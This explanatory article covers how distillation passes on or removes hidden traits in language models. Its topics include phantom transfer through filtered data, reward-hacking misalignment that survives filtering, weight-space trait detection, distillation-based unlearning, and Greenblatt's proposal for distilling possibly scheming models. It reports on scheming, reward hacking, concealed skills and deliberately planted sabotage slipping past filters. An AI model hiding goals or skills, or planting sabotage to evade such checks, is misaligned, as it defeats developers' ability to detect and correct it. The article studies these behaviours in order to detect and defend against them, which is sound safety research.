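A student can acquire a teacher's preference even from data filtered to remove mentions of it. In a variant called phantom transfer, which Draganov and colleagues introduced in 2026, the teacher has a preference, such as a liking for the United Kingdom, and answers ordinary instructions. Rules and a language model then remove answers that refer to the country. The language model is given the target and also checks for subtle signs of the preference. When Feng and colleagues trained Gemma students on this filtered data, the students still acquired the preference.

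But Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work in which people and language models could often identify the preference by reading the filtered data. Some researchers think the clues left in that data explain why phantom transfer works even between unrelated models. A better filter might remove such clues, but it would not help against a signal in number sequences that no reader can recognize, although that signal is much weaker when teacher and student have different weights.

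Filtering out episodes of bad behavior can also fail because such episodes lead to a broader trait, which the student may still learn from the remaining data. Askin and colleagues cite work on *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. In that work, removing the reward-hacking episodes from the distillation data did not remove the misalignment from the student.

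### Comparing the student with its starting model

If the teacher and student share a trait, it is more useful to compare the student with the model it started from than with the teacher. The starting model never had the trait, so differences between its answers or weights and the student's can show what training added.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, use the weights and don't need to know the trait. They have one teacher write several datasets for different tasks, and train a separate copy of the starting model on each. A trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, while useful skills vary with the task. Their estimate of the trait's direction in weight space is

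û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average weight change and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. When the directions vary independently, this divides the average change along each direction by its variance.

Suppose three datasets change the weights by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 along the trait direction, and by 6, 3 and 3 along a skill direction. The averages are 1 and 4, so the skill dominates the average change. The variances are about 0.0067 and 2, and dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the trait and 2 for the skill. The developer can then exaggerate the change along the estimated direction and read the model's answers to identify the trait, or remove the change.

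In tests on Qwen2.5-7B with seven new tasks, the method recovered preferences for animals and suppressed them with almost no effect on task performance. But it returns a direction even when there is no trait, and it could miss a trait that only some of the datasets pass on. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a method that needs only one student. It compares the student's weight change with directions for individual words, which it calculates from the starting model.

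How the teacher acquired its trait may affect how easy the trait is to find. Hadley and Gultepe looked for the words that a student's internal changes favoured. When they gave the teacher its preference by adding a fixed vector to its features, the top words for a student that preferred cats included "Cats" and "CAT". When they used a system prompt instead, the top words seemed unrelated to the animal, although the student had acquired the preference.

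### A suppressed skill that the student leaves behind

Distillation can also remove a hidden skill. Developers sometimes use *unlearning*, further training to make a model bad at a dangerous task. The model then fails tests of the skill, but a little training on the task often restores the skill. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that a student with random starting weights copies the unlearned model's behaviour but recovers the skill much more slowly than that model does.

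They mainly used two small tests. In one, they trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, then tried to remove its Korean. In the other, they trained a model on arithmetic, then tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. For comparison, they also trained models without the unwanted material.

Models with nearly identical outputs can still differ in hidden capabilities. Lee and colleagues trained both a random student and the model that knew Korean to match the outputs of a model that had never learned it, and both did so almost perfectly. They then trained all three models on Korean for up to 500 steps. The model that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the random student learned it about as slowly as the model that had never seen it. The arithmetic test gave the same pattern.

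The result also held for practical unlearning methods, which only approximate a model that never learned the skill. Distilled students relearned the skill much more slowly than their unlearned teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The benefit was smaller for arithmetic with one method, RMU, which had left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the wanted tasks and 6.8% on the unwanted ones. A better method left the teacher with 80% and 1.3%.

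Training a random student is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging a copy of the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. Each new weight is

(1 − α) · old weight + α · β · random value

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, an old weight of 0.50 and a random value of −0.20 give a new weight of 0.20 − 0.012 = 0.188. A larger α removes more of the hidden skill but makes the repair take longer. The method, called UNDO, at its strongest setting matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

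UNDO worked less well for Gemma-2-2B and knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons. It slowed relearning, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods balanced the two about as well. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data for distillation as was used for the original pretraining.

### Using relearning speed as a signal

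An unlearned teacher and its random student can agree on every ordinary test, including tests of the forbidden skill. They differ only after further training, so a checker who suspects a particular hidden skill could measure how quickly each model learns it:

1. Distil the suspect model into a student with random starting weights, until the two perform similarly.
2. Train a separate copy of each on the same examples of the suspected skill, with several learning rates.
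3. At each step, compare the best result for each model.
4. Repeat this with an unrelated skill that neither model has.

If the suspect model reaches 50% accuracy on multiplication after 20 training steps and the student needs 300, the suspect model probably still contained the skill. The test also needs an unrelated skill as a control, because the student might be slower at learning everything. It can't find a skill the checker hasn't thought of, and distilling a large general model from random weights may cost too much.

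The random starting weights matter here for the same reason that shared weights matter in subliminal learning. A student that starts from the suspect model's weights could keep the skill while learning not to show it, as the model that could once handle Korean did.

### Greenblatt's proposal for misaligned models

Ryan Greenblatt proposed a more ambitious use of distillation in *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* (Redwood Research, 2025). A developer whose powerful model may be *scheming* (pursuing its own goals while pretending to cooperate) could train a weaker, trusted model to imitate it on carefully chosen tasks. The original training may have needed tasks that encouraged reward hacking, but the developer can leave those out of the distillation data and filter out any remaining bad behaviour. The weaker model might then gain the powerful model's abilities without its hidden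 goals.

Greenblatt also suggests using the training process to detect sabotage. At first, the student is honest but too weak to recognize subtle sabotage in the strong model's work. By the end, it may understand the sabotage but have become a schemer itself. In between, it may understand the sabotage and still report it if asked. The developer could put the most suspicious examples late in training and question the student along the way.

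He calls these techniques "mildly to moderately promising" and gives three main reasons why removing misalignment may fail:

- Some bad behaviour may be too subtle to filter out, especially if the strong model plants it deliberately.
- Even harmless outputs may contain enough information for the student to develop the same internal structure as the strong model.
- Training may tend to turn any sufficiently capable model into a schemer, whatever data it uses.

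Experiments on subliminal learning show that harmless data can pass on a model's traits, most strongly when teacher and student share starting weights. A central version of the proposal meets this condition because it distils a model back into its own base model to save compute. In the chess experiments of Dubiński and colleagues, students acquired a tendency to hack from numbers alone. A randomly initialised student, or one from another model family, would be less likely to pick up traits this way but would take more compute to train.

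Lee and colleagues tested a related idea, also discussed by Greenblatt, that distillation can control which skills a model has. Their results support this for skills that the developer can name and suppress before distillation. Removing an unknown goal from a capable model that may be hiding it is much harder. None of the experiments above tests whether a student passes through an honest period in which it can report sabotage, or whether distillation turns a consistent schemer into a less coherent and less dangerous one.

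### When agreement is no reassurance

Agreement between teacher and student is strong evidence against a trait only if distillation would probably have removed it. Suppose a checker thinks there is a 10% chance that the teacher has a trait, and uses a test that always reveals a difference if the student has lost it. If students keep such traits 80% of the time, agreement lowers the chance only to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.90), or about 8%. If students keep them 5% of the time, agreement lowers it to about 0.6%.

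Agreement between teacher and student is weak evidence that the teacher has no hidden trait if the student started from the teacher's weights or from the same base model, even if the training data never mentions the trait. Agreement with a randomly initialized student is better evidence that the teacher has no hidden preferences or goals, provided the test would reveal them. It is almost no evidence about a skill the teacher is suppressing, because a student without the skill gives the same answers. To detect a suppressed skill, the checker has to train both models further and see which one learns faster.
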